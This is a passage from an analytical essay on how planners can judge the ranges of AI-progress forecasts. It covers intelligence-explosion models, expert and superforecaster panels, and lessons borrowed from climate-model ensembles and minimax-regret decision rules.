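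In Tadepalli's model, AI progress has two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI systems can do, and efficiency is the amount of research they do with a given amount of computing power. Without enough capability, the remaining human tasks hold everything up. Without enough efficiency, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion requires the returns to both to be above 1:

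efficiency returns = efficiency growth / labour growth

capability returns = k × s × horizon growth / ((1 − σ) × labour growth).

The second formula converts METR's time horizons into the share of tasks that AI systems can do, and k measures how much that share rises as the horizon lengthens. At the baseline value of k, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The parameter s is the share of horizon growth that comes from better software rather than more computing power, and σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another.

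Tadepalli drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times. The growth rates below are in logarithmic units, in which 0.69 means doubling every year.

| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 |
| Growth of research labour | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 |
| Growth of METR's 50% time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 |
| Share of horizon growth due to software (s) | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 |
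| Automation from longer horizons (k) | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
| Substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

At the baseline, efficiency returns are 1.07, barely enough for an explosion, and capability returns are 3.45. An explosion happened in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, only efficiency was too slow. Tadepalli says 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges were chosen to span the published evidence and the data are too noisy to support a precise figure.

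Efficiency growth has the largest effect on whether an explosion happens. Learning its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest did.

The simulation's range for this crucial input is narrower than the spread of the estimates behind it. Tadepalli combined four estimates (1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09 a year) by taking their weighted average and drawing values from a distribution around it. The lowest estimate is so far below the resulting range that 200,000 draws would almost certainly include nothing near it. There is reason to discount that estimate, since it leaves out improvements whose benefits only appear in very large training runs, but Tadepalli still gave it a sixth of the weight. If the simulation had instead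 picked one of the four estimates for each draw according to those weights, about a sixth of the draws would have used the low estimate, and virtually none of those would have led to an explosion. A Monte Carlo simulation can therefore leave out an outcome that would be likely if one of its source estimates were correct.

The model also omits the computing power needed for experiments, a requirement that could prevent an explosion. It could also miss an explosion, because it treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person does as merely more efficient.

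### Swapping the equation

A planner can test how much an extreme forecast depends on its equation by substituting another and keeping the data fixed. The new equation must match today's observed values for the growth rate of A and how quickly that rate is rising. The planner then compares how far the fastest date moves with how far it moves when the parameters vary instead.

The table does this for four equations, with times in months from full automation. All four start with the same growth rate and acceleration for a given r. There are reasons to think Ord's A log A and the three-month delay might be realistic. The last equation, in which dA/dt is proportional to an exponential of A, appears in Ord's list of growth laws as a mathematical example, and nobody proposes it as a model of AI.

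| Equation | Tenfold gain, r = 1.386 | Tenfold gain, r = 2.094 | Thousandfold gain, r = 1.386 | Thousandfold gain, r = 2.094 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 9.9 | 5.4 | 15.5 | 5.9 |
| A log A | 10.7 | 7.4 | 21.8 | 12.7 |
| Power law with three-month delay | 11.4 | 8.3 | 23.5 | 13.9 |
| Exponential of A | 4.7 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 3.1 |

For a tenfold gain under the power law, raising r to the top of its interval brings the date forward by 4.5 months. Switching to A log A or adding the delay moves that fastest date back by two or three months, so r matters more than the choice among these three equations. For a thousandfold gain, raising r brings the date forward by 9.6 months, and either change to the equation moves it back by about seven or eight, which more than doubles the shortest time to that gain with the same data. If the planner asks when A becomes infinite, either change moves the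 answer from 5.9 months to never.

By contrast, the exponential of A gives an earlier date even at the central value of r than the power law does at the top of the interval. The data therefore do not rule out forecasts shorter than 5.9 months. A planner who rejects them has to do so on the grounds that no known mechanism would produce such fast progress.

New data would take a while to settle the matter. After six months at the central value of r, A would have grown 3.1-fold under the power law and 3.0-fold under A log A, and no existing measure of AI progress is precise enough to tell them apart. Ord points out that measurements over a limited period can't show whether growth will reach infinity, because that depends on returns at levels of A that nobody has seen yet. Li and colleagues calculated how long an ideal observer, who sees every idea arrive, would need to distinguish accelerating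 progress from a steady exponential with 5% error rates. If each idea doubles A, the observer needs nine ideas, which take 17 months on average and leave less than two months before the blow-up. If each idea adds 1%, the observer needs about seven months, which leaves ten before the blow-up.

The slow tail is just as sensitive to the form of the equation. With r at 0.727, growth under the power law slows but still reaches a thousandfold gain after about 11 years. If the growth rate instead falls by an equal amount with each doubling of A, starting from the same speed and the same deceleration, growth stops at a gain of about 38-fold.

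For some questions the equation matters less than the inputs. If Tadepalli's model required only efficiency, 56% of the draws would lead to an explosion. Adding the capability requirement lowers this to 49%, whereas the share ranges from 0% with the slowest efficiency growth to 85% with the fastest. Better measurements of efficiency would therefore help a planner judge whether an explosion is likely. But much of the uncertainty about the earliest date of a very large gain would remain even with better measurements of r.

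Like the test of shared inputs, this one depends on which alternatives somebody thinks to try. None of the four equations describes AI researchers that become more intelligent as well as more numerous, and Ord notes that modelling this remains an important gap. So the power law may not be a cautious choice for a planner worried about speed, even though the two swaps that have a rationale both delay the fastest date.

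## Panels of experts and superforecasters: counting outcomes beyond the stated limits

A planner might trust the range of answers from a panel of forecasters more than the range from a set of models, because people can allow for things that equations leave out. Panels also answer many questions about the next few years, so a planner can count how often outcomes fall outside the forecasters' stated limits.

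### How panels state their limits

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two large panels that cover AI. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, about half of the 169 members were experts in the relevant fields, and the rest were superforecasters, people with some of the most accurate records in earlier tournaments. Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, describes four stages over four months, with incentives for accuracy and for writing persuasive arguments. The institute wanted to see whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, so the final answers were not independent.

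The institute has surveyed its current panel, LEAP, about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts and 60 superforecasters. For questions about a quantity, members typically give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles.

The spread in these answers comes from each expert's own uncertainty and from disagreement between experts. Murphy and colleagues pooled the experts' distributions for the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, and got a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. The variance of such a pool is the average variance of the individual distributions plus the variance of their means. Individual uncertainty accounted for 53% of the variance, and disagreement for 47%. Across all questions of this kind, the split was 49% to 51%. A planner who considers only the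 differences between experts' central forecasts therefore leaves out about half of the variance.

Quartiles, however, don't show where the tail is. The median expert in spring 2026 gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. A planner who wants the date by which AGI has a 1-in-20 chance of arriving has to guess the shape of the distribution before 2039. Spreading the first 25% evenly from spring 2026 to 2039 puts that date around the end of 2028, while a log-normal curve fitted to the quartiles puts it in 2032.

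A published percentage may not be the probability of an outcome. LEAP asked members what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a member who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and 77% "moderate" sees no chance that "rapid" will be the most common choice. titotal published an analysis of the error, and the institute revised its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

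### How the AI questions turned out

By late 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that members had assigned to results AI systems later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
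| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

If these are the chances of progress at least that fast, AI progressed faster than both groups' median expectations in all four cases. Only the superforecasters put any result below 5%, and that was the gold medal. A planner who prepared for everything the experts considered at least 5% likely would have been ready for all four results.

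LEAP's experts also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In late 2025, their median forecast for the best score was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey closed. That result exceeded the median forecast for 2026 but may not have exceeded the upper quartile, which the institute's summary doesn't give. The score was also based on only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved 5, according to a note below the summary. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get five or more right about 5% of the time, and because the forecast was for the best score by any model, there are several chances for a lucky result.

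The panel's forecasts for METR's time horizons have done better so far. In April and May 2026, members predicted the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of the year. The median was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Claude Mythos at 3 hours 6 minutes. That was already past the public's median and close to the other two, with more than seven months left. (Naam's figure of 4 hours for the same model would be past all three.)

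The panel's longer forecasts look more doubtful because they imply a sharp slowdown. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings from the Mythos result, and even at METR's long-run doubling time of 207 days, that would take just over nine months.

Even forecasters who expect fast progress can still underestimate it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for 2025 were very close on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems (40% forecast, 40.7% actual), too low on a cybersecurity benchmark (62% forecast, 82% actual) and too high on a programming benchmark (88% forecast, 80.9% actual). They expected the combined annualized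 revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that AI models would match superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting skill, in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that they probably had by July 2026, which is inside the interval. But *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that professional forecasters still led individual AI systems on another leaderboard.

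### The counting test

To test the tail directly, a planner needs limits with a stated chance of being exceeded. Suppose that forecasters answer 20 questions, each with a limit that they expect progress to exceed 5% of the time. On average, one outcome in the 20 should do so. If the limits are right and the outcomes are independent, the chance that exactly j of them exceed their limits is

P(j) = C(20, j) × 0.05^j × 0.95^(20−j),

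where C(20, j) is the number of ways to choose j questions out of 20. Adding up the terms gives a 7.5% chance of three or more, a 1.6% chance of four or more, and a 0.3% chance of five or more. A planner who counts five has good reason to think the limits are too tight.

A count of two or three is much weaker evidence that the limits are sound. If outcomes really exceed them 15% of the time, three times as often as stated, the chance of counting four or more is still only 35%. Showing that limits are too loose is also hard, because even correct limits have a 36% chance of producing no excesses in 20 questions. That chance falls below 5% only with at least 59 questions. Forecasting tournaments can be that large. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) counted 69 clearly resolved questions out of 111. But the calculation assumes that outcomes are independent, which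 is rarely true of questions about AI.

### One surprise can decide many questions

Suppose that in 10% of possible futures a new training method makes AI progress much faster than expected, and progress then exceeds each limit 40% of the time. In the other 90%, it exceeds each limit only 1.1% of the time. Every limit is still correct, since progress exceeds it 5% of the time overall (0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 1.1%). But the chance that progress exceeds at least five of the 20 limits is now 9.5%, compared with 0.3% if the questions were independent. The correlation between any two questions is about 0.29, so the 20 questions provide only as much evidence as 20/(1 + 19 × 0.29), or about three, independent ones.

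The tournament's four AI results are probably correlated too, because the same models tend to do well on all of these tests. All four fell in the fastest 20.1% of what the superforecasters expected. If the forecasts were good, the chance of that would be 0.16% (0.201 to the fourth power) with independent outcomes, and 20.1% if a single surprise about language models decided all four. The true chance is probably between the two.

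Forecasts can also share an input, as Cotra's anchors did. The survey that Epoch AI analysed gave everyone an outdated starting revenue of $4.7 billion. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, so anyone who multiplied the survey's figure by an expected growth rate started too low. This doesn't explain the whole miss, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling even the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

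Adding questions from other fields makes the outcomes more independent, but it can hide underestimates of AI progress, which are the errors a planner cares about. Forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. A combined count could show the right number of surprisingly fast outcomes even if nearly all of them were in AI. It is better to count AI separately, choose questions that depend on different kinds of progress, and count several benchmarks that one new model could beat as little more than one outcome.

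### The earliest answer among thousands

Large surveys of AI researchers have the opposite problem. In 2022 and again in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of people who had presented work at leading AI conferences, and the respondents' forecasts varied enormously. If the true date were exchangeable with 2,000 such forecasts, it would fall before the earliest only about once in 2,000 times. But a survey that size almost certainly includes somebody who misread the question or answered carelessly. If one respondent in a thousand names next year for one of these reasons, there is an 86% chance that at least one of the 2,000 does. The earliest date is then a very safe bound, but knowing that AGI will not arrive before next year doesn't help a planner.

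Some people in the survey of 421 forecasters also predicted an impossible result. When asked for the best score on METR's RE-Bench, they gave numbers above 1.82. Epoch AI had calculated from the maximum for each task that no system could average more than that, and it suspects that these forecasters had not considered the maximum at all. The actual best score was 1.13, so an upper limit set at the highest forecast would have been correct, but it would not have ruled out any possible score.

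A planner can get a more useful bound, at some loss of safety, by ignoring the most extreme answers. If one date is drawn from each of 2,000 respondents' distributions, and the actual date is exchangeable with those draws, there is a 100/2,001 chance, or about 5%, that the actual date will come before the hundredth-earliest draw. A few careless answers would barely change this bound, but the real chance could be much higher if the respondents share an error.

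### When agreement is evidence

Sarma and colleagues treat the shift towards earlier AGI dates as a real signal and call it "timeline compression". But forecasters can all move to earlier dates without agreeing more. If three people who expect to wait 10, 20 and 60 years each shorten the wait by 30%, to 7, 14 and 42, the range narrows from 50 years to 35, but the longest wait is still six times the shortest. Sarma and colleagues also report that people who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still often reach very different conclusions.

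In the surveys of researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. According to the report, changing how a survey frames the question can move the answers by ten to 15 years. The wording may not have caused the shift, but a shift of that size is weak evidence of new knowledge.

Agreement among forecasters is stronger evidence when they relied on different information. Suppose two people start at 50% for some event and each moves to 80% after seeing different, independent evidence. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by four, so together they give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. If both people read the same paper, the combined forecast should stay at 80%. The average is 80% in both cases, which is why Murphy and colleagues warn that pooling well-calibrated forecasts can produce a poorly calibrated one. A planner who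 suspects that the panel has a shared blind spot may still be better off using the more cautious average.

LEAP has recorded one case of convergence between experts and superforecasters. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap roughly halved. The superforecasters had been further off on the tournament's AI questions, and if they learned from that, they should have moved towards the experts. But both groups saw the same models come out between the two surveys, so the superforecasters' move adds little evidence to the experts'.

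Forecasts can also agree for reasons unrelated to evidence. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which describes an older expert survey, remarks that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years away, no matter when they are made. If forecasters keep agreeing while the predicted date keeps receding, their agreement is a habit, and planners should give it almost no weight. Agreement deserves much more weight if forecasters wrote down their views separately, relied on different evidence, and said in advance what would change their minds.

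### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord responds to lasting disagreement by adopting a broad distribution instead of choosing a side. In *Broad timelines*, he argues that anyone with a narrow range must think that equally well-informed people who disagree are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly, even though such people should be the ones seeing more clearly about half the time. Many of them have broad distributions themselves. Ord thinks a reasonable option for a planner is to mix the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI who expects slower progress. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast later, and Erdil has moved his earlier.

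The tournament somewhat supports his argument. Members' accuracy on the resolved questions barely correlated with their views on long-term risks, so a planner can't settle the disagreement by picking the people with the best short-term record.

Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He concludes that governments should hedge more against early arrival, but that slow projects, such as founding a research field, deserve support too. A book might take five years to have any influence, but he thinks it would probably still be in time to matter, since he sees about a 1-in-5 chance of transformative AI within those five years.

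Some readers accept the broad distribution but reject this conclusion, arguing that most people should still concentrate on early arrival because it is more dangerous, fewer people are preparing for it, and a world that resembles the present one is easier to plan for. Work aimed at early arrival also tends to remain useful if AI comes late, while work that needs 15 years is of little help if AI comes in three. This argument seems right for many individual choices but is weaker as advice for everyone at once, since some useful projects take too long to start late.

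Another objection is that the breadth of Ord's forecast may come partly from his definition of transformative AI instead of from doubt about AI. His examples include systems that could take over from humanity, that make half of all people permanently unemployable, or that double the pace of technological progress, and these could happen decades apart. Ord agrees that they could happen at different times, but replies that a precise milestone can be less useful. For instance, a forecast of when AI could do 99% of remote jobs depends heavily on the last 1%, which hardly matters for when the world changes.

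Readers also pointed out that most people find a whole distribution hard to use. One suggested publishing the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles instead. LEAP typically asks for the middle three. If it also asked for the 5th and 95th, planners would no longer have to guess where the panel's tails lie, and could count how often outcomes fall outside that range.

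## Climate models: a range as the least uncertainty to plan for

Climate scientists publish 5th and 95th percentiles, but mostly for the end of this century, so nobody can yet count how often outcomes fall outside them. Scientists have still had to tell governments how far to trust these ranges. At times they have concluded that a range deserved less confidence than the models implied, and at other times that the most extreme models in a range were too extreme to believe.

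A climate model is a computer simulation that divides the atmosphere and oceans into boxes and calculates how heat, air and water move between them. Modellers have to approximate anything smaller than a box, such as a cloud, and different teams do this in different ways.

### Two ways to build an ensemble

A multi-model ensemble explores some structural error by collecting models from different institutes. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* reports several dozen groups around the world, each running at least one version of its own model. A perturbed-physics ensemble explores parameter uncertainty within one model structure by varying uncertain parameters, such as the speed at which ice falls through clouds.

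In its 2013 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, warned that neither kind of ensemble adequately samples the possible ways to build a climate model. Institutes decide for themselves whether to contribute to a multi-model ensemble, so its members are neither a random sample nor a systematic one. Institutes also tend to submit their best model, and few try to build one at the edge of what is plausible. Some studies have argued that multi-model ensembles undersample the tails for such reasons, though others found them well calibrated for some large-scale quantities.

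Perturbed-physics ensembles are more systematic, but every member lacks whatever the base model leaves out. The share of runs that gives a particular result also depends on an arbitrary choice of which quantity to sample evenly. In *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions*, Stainforth, Allen and colleagues (2007) point out that a modeller could vary either how fast ice falls or how long it stays in the cloud. One is the inverse of the other, so the simulations are the same. Suppose the modeller samples evenly from half to double the standard value. Two-thirds of the runs have faster-falling ice than the standard model if the quantity sampled is fall speed, but only one-third do if it is residence time.

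The fastest and slowest ice are the same in both ensembles, so changing the label leaves the range the same but alters the frequencies within it. Multi-model ensembles have a similar problem. Stainforth (2024), in *My Climate Risk Interdisciplinary Learning Group*, attributes it to the lack of any way to measure distances between possible models. Without such a measure, nobody can say what an even sample of possible models would look like.

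### The non-discountable envelope

Stainforth and colleagues therefore proposed using the range of an ensemble's results and ignoring how many members fall in each part of it. In their example, 408 versions of one model simulated how doubling carbon dioxide would change winter rainfall around the Mediterranean, and the results ranged from a 28% fall to a 20% rise. They called this range, also known as the non-discountable envelope, a "lower bound on the maximum range of uncertainty". A planner has no grounds to dismiss a result inside the range, because a serious model produced it. Results outside the range remain possible, because it will probably widen as scientists try more models.

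A water company that accepted this would test its reservoirs against both the 28% fall and the 20% rise. It would not assume that the most common result in the ensemble was the most likely one, or that a 30% fall was impossible.

The climate models of 2007 left out the carbon cycle and much of atmospheric chemistry, so there were physical reasons to expect outcomes outside their range. Stainforth and colleagues knew of a growing number of missing processes that could make climate change worse, and of none that would substantially reduce it. Agreement between institutes did not rule out such outcomes, because their researchers learn from the same textbooks, read each other's papers and work within the same limits on computing power.

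But some of the spread comes from chance. When the same researchers ran one unchanged model 49 times from slightly different starting conditions, average winter rainfall over eight years varied by about 17%. Daron and Stainforth (2013), in *On predicting climate under climate change*, used a far simpler model of the atmosphere and ocean and concluded that it may take several hundred runs to determine a model's own climate. Each version in the Mediterranean ensemble had one to seven runs, so some of the extreme results may have been due to chance. Averaging more runs of each version would narrow the envelope, but as Stainforth (2014) notes in *Challenges in the Interpretation of Ensembles*, a planner then has to add the chance variation back, because the real climate has it too.

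### How the IPCC adjusts the range

In its 2013 report, the IPCC projected that global temperature would rise by 1.1 to 2.6 °C between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100 under a middle path of greenhouse gas concentrations. It calculated this range as the models' average plus or minus 1.64 standard deviations, which would contain 90% of a normal distribution. Yet it called the range only "likely". *Long-term Climate Change*, a chapter of the report, defines "likely" as a probability of 66% to 100%, while the next term up, "very likely", starts at 90%.

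Erica Thompson, then at the London School of Economics, worked out what follows from this in *Implications of expert assessment of climate model (in)adequacy*. If the range has a 66% chance of containing the real temperature, there is a 34% chance that it does not. The models account for 10 percentage points of that. The other 24, or roughly one chance in four, must come from the possibility that the models are wrong in ways nobody has yet identified. This applies the same allowance for a fallible argument to a whole range.

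The allowance is large. If the real distribution is normal and the range contains exactly 66% of it, the real standard deviation is 1.7 times that of the models, and a true 90% range would run from about 0.6 to 3.1 °C. The LSE paper cautions that the distribution's shape outside the published range is undefined and may include a longer tail of very warm outcomes. Even if warming is equally likely to fall above or below the range, the chance of exceeding 2.6 °C is about one in six, so the top of the range is a poor estimate of the worst case.

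One in four is probably best read as an upper limit, because the IPCC's "likely" covers everything from 66% upwards. An author who thought 80% would have had to use the same word. The IPCC also says it chose the lower term partly to allow for uncertainty about how strongly gases and particles alter the Earth's heat balance. Scientists knew about this uncertainty but the models did not fully explore it, so not all of the adjustment was for unknown errors.

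The chapter's authors made this judgement after finding that the models' range for warming under steadily rising carbon dioxide was similar to the range assessed from several lines of evidence, including observations. They had high confidence in the result for the end of the century, when carbon dioxide dominates, and medium confidence for mid-century. They used the model range this way only for global temperature. They described the result as an expert assessment that was "not probabilistic", and said that no agreed formal method existed.

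Nobody can check the 2081–2100 ranges for decades. The same report also gave a likely rise of 0.3 to 0.7 °C for 2016–2035, according to GreenFacts, a site that summarises scientific reports. Climate Lab Book's *Near-term global surface temperature projections in IPCC AR5* describes the nearer forecasts as welcome because scientists could soon test them. But that period won't end for another nine years, and it will provide only one outcome to compare with the forecasts. For its 2021 report, the IPCC released the data and instructions outsiders need to reproduce its temperature ranges, although reproducing them cannot show whether an allowance for unknown errors was the right size.

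### Models that overshoot

The planner has the opposite problem when a member is too extreme. In *Uncertainty in the predictions of the climate response*, Stainforth, Aina and colleagues (2005) reported the first results of climateprediction.net, which ran thousands of simulations with different versions of one model. The researchers estimated each version's climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, by simulating 15 years with ordinary carbon dioxide and 15 with twice as much. The estimates ranged from under 2 °C to over 11 °C among versions that were as realistic as other leading models.

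The IPCC concluded in 2021 that climate sensitivity was very likely between 2 and 5 °C, with a best estimate of 3 °C. A planner who took the hottest model version as the worst case would have prepared for more than twice the top of that range.

The standard formula for feedback shows how a model can get so far out:

S = 1.2 °C / (1 − f).

Here S is the sensitivity, 1.2 °C is roughly the warming without any feedbacks, and f is the combined strength of feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which traps more heat. An f of 0.6 gives 3 °C and an f of 0.76 gives 5 °C. Raising f by another 0.13, to 0.89, gives about 11 °C, so the most extreme versions need not have had extreme feedbacks. RealClimate (2007), in an account of work by Roe and Baker, explains that a little doubt about the feedbacks makes very high sensitivities hard to rule out for the same reason. In the same way, the waits for an intelligence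 explosion become very long when the returns to research are only just high enough.

Comparing such versions with today's average climate does little to show that they are wrong. According to a talk by Stainforth, one aim of the experiment was to find combinations of parameters that hardly affect the average climate but greatly change the sensitivity. To discount these versions, scientists need evidence of how the real climate responded when something changed it. The warming of the 20th century and the last ice age both provide some. According to RealClimate, Annan and Hargreaves combined the two records in 2006 and got a much narrower distribution of sensitivity.

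As with forecasters who agree, the second record strengthens the case only if it is independent evidence. It adds nothing if scientists interpret both records using the same mistaken assumption.

Some newer models also warm too fast. *Climate Change 2021* (IPCC, 2021) reports that the average of the latest ensemble was within 0.2 °C of observed temperatures over most of the historical period, but some models had warmed more than the world did and others less. The IPCC used three published methods to constrain the models' forecasts for this century with past observations, and the constrained ranges were narrower than the raw ones. In 2013 the IPCC had lowered its confidence in the models' range, and in 2021 it narrowed the range itself. Both decisions relied on evidence from outside the ensemble, because the spread of the models could not have shown which correction was needed.

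Stainforth is wary of this kind of selection. He argues that every climate model disagrees with some observations, so it is unclear how bad a model must be before anyone should discard it. Modellers have also used many of those observations to develop the models. In a 2007 paper, he, Allen and others called it futile to weight models by how well they reproduce recent climate. Such weighting could rank a model whose error is five times the margin of uncertainty above one whose error is seven times, even though neither is realistic.

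This objection is strong for rainfall in one region. It is weaker for global temperature, because a model that overstates past warming has failed at something close to what it is being used to predict. Stainforth and colleagues also accept leaving a model out if its extreme response depends on a process that its design prevents it from representing, or if it matches a wide range of observations substantially less well than the best models do. Stainforth's example is removing model versions in which unusually little surrounding air mixes into rising clouds, a setting that other researchers later tested. Removing a group of models for a physical reason is safer than trimming whichever results look too high, because others can dispute the reason.

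### Treating each model in turn as the truth

Scientists can partly test a method of making ranges without waiting for the outcome. They hold one model out, treat its projection as the real outcome, and build a range from the other models. After doing this for every model, they count how often the range contained the held-out projection. The IPCC describes a related method, in which researchers measure how far each held-out model lies from the rest and use that distance to estimate how far the real world might lie from all of them.

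The test cannot use the full range from lowest to highest, because the result is fixed in advance. In any ensemble of ten different values, eight fall inside the range of the other nine, and the highest and lowest fall outside it, whether the ensemble is good or bad. The test is informative only with a range whose failure rate can vary, such as one that is supposed to contain 90% of outcomes.

Even then, shared code makes the hold-out test too lenient. Suppose five institutes each submit two nearly identical versions of their model. If a scientist holds out only the hottest model, the other version stays in the ensemble and differs from it by a few hundredths of a degree, so the ensemble seems to have covered an extreme outcome. If the scientist holds out both versions, the other eight models may fall short of them by a whole degree. Holding out whole families of models is therefore a better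 test.

Treating models as one family instead of as independent can change the conclusion completely. Stainforth fitted a curve to the relationship between regional and global climate change across many model versions. A standard test put the probability that the curve was consistent with the data at 100% when he counted every version as independent, and at practically zero when he assumed that only a quarter were. He suggests that researchers might judge dependence by what goes into the models instead of by how similar their results are.

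Holding out families of models still can't reveal an error they all share, because the test uses another climate model in place of the real outcome. In the earlier worked example, the members had a standard deviation of 1 and reality had one of 2. With many such members, a 90% range would pass the test by containing about 90% of the held-out models, but it would contain the real outcome only 59% of the time. Failing the test shows that a method's ranges are too narrow even for worlds that resemble the models, while passing is much weaker evidence that they are wide enough.

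### Bounds without probabilities

Some economists would give planners the range without attaching any probability to it. Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021), in *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, borrow the concept of partial identification from econometrics, the branch of economics that draws conclusions from data. Data and credible assumptions often narrow a quantity to a set of values without singling one out. Researchers can then report the set that follows from weak assumptions, add a stronger assumption, and report the smaller set. Each added assumption makes the answer more precise but less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

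For climate sensitivity, the weak assumption might be that some version of the model in the climateprediction.net experiment is about right, which gives a range from under 2 °C to over 11 °C. Also assuming that scientists have correctly interpreted past warming and the ice ages lowers the top of the range to roughly 5 °C. A reader who doubts the second assumption can go back to the wider range.

Manski and colleagues object to averaging models because equal weights have no compelling justification and better ones are hard to find. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) suggests that modellers have kept combining their forecasts because they believe policymakers need a single number. A planner can instead use a decision rule that needs no weights, such as min-max or min-max regret. Under min-max, the planner chooses the policy whose worst result is least bad, which in practice means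 planning for the most pessimistic model. Under min-max regret, the planner measures how far each policy falls short of the best policy under each model, then chooses the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

The table gives an example with invented costs.

| Policy | Cost if the mild model is right | Cost if the severe model is right | Cost if the very severe model is right | Largest regret, first two models | Largest regret, all three |
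|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light cuts | 1 | 12 | 40 | 6 | 30 |
| Medium cuts | 3 | 8 | 25 | 2 | 15 |
| Heavy cuts | 6 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

With the first two models, min-max leads to heavy cuts, because their cost never exceeds 6. Min-max regret leads to medium cuts, which are never more than 2 worse than the best available policy. Adding the very severe model changes the min-max regret choice to heavy cuts.

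Neither rule protects a planner from a model that overshoots. If the very severe model is another 11 °C version, it changes the policy that min-max regret recommends. A planner who gave it a 1% probability, and gave 60% to the mild model and 39% to the severe one, would still choose medium cuts to minimise the expected cost. The choice of which models to admit therefore has much of the influence on policy that probabilities would otherwise have, and planners should make it just as openly.

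The method gives usable answers. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) combines six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1% to 7%. A discount rate sets how much less a cost counts for each year it lies in the future. The policy with the smallest maximum regret across all 42 combinations keeps warming below 2 °C for most of the weights the study gives to costs and damages. This result holds only if one of the six models is close to the truth. Manski and colleagues acknowledge that all the models may omit something important, and regret calculated across those models doesn't measure how the policy would perform if they do.

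Critics reply that planners need probabilities. The EDHEC Climate Institute argues that without them, policymakers can't distinguish a remote risk from an immediate one and investors can't price assets. *Towards a definition of climate science* makes a similar complaint about the IPCC's 2001 forecast of 1.4 to 5.8 °C of warming. Damage at the top of that range could be orders of magnitude greater than at the bottom, so the expected cost depends on where in the range the probability lies. An insurer or investor may therefore have to adopt something like the IPCC's rough probabilities. An engineer who only has to decide whether a dam can survive a given flood can use the envelope without probabilities. Regret is most useful when a government has to choose between policies and its advisers can't agree on any weights.

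### What AI forecasters can borrow

Climate models have much firmer foundations than models of AI progress. They all start from the conservation of energy, mass and momentum, whereas nobody knows of a law that fixes the returns to AI research. Climate scientists can also test a suspiciously extreme model against more than a century of measured warming and against an ice age. METR's time horizons go back only to 2019 and include no period in which AI systems did most of the research, so it is harder to show that a very fast takeoff model overestimates progress. If climate scientists call a 90% model range only "likely", AI forecasters should be at least as cautious about their own ranges.

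Most of the factors known to be missing from the climate models would have made the projected outcomes worse, so planners had some idea which end of the range to extend. Lifland's adjustments to his team's AI model went in both directions, so an AI planner probably has to extend the range at both ends.

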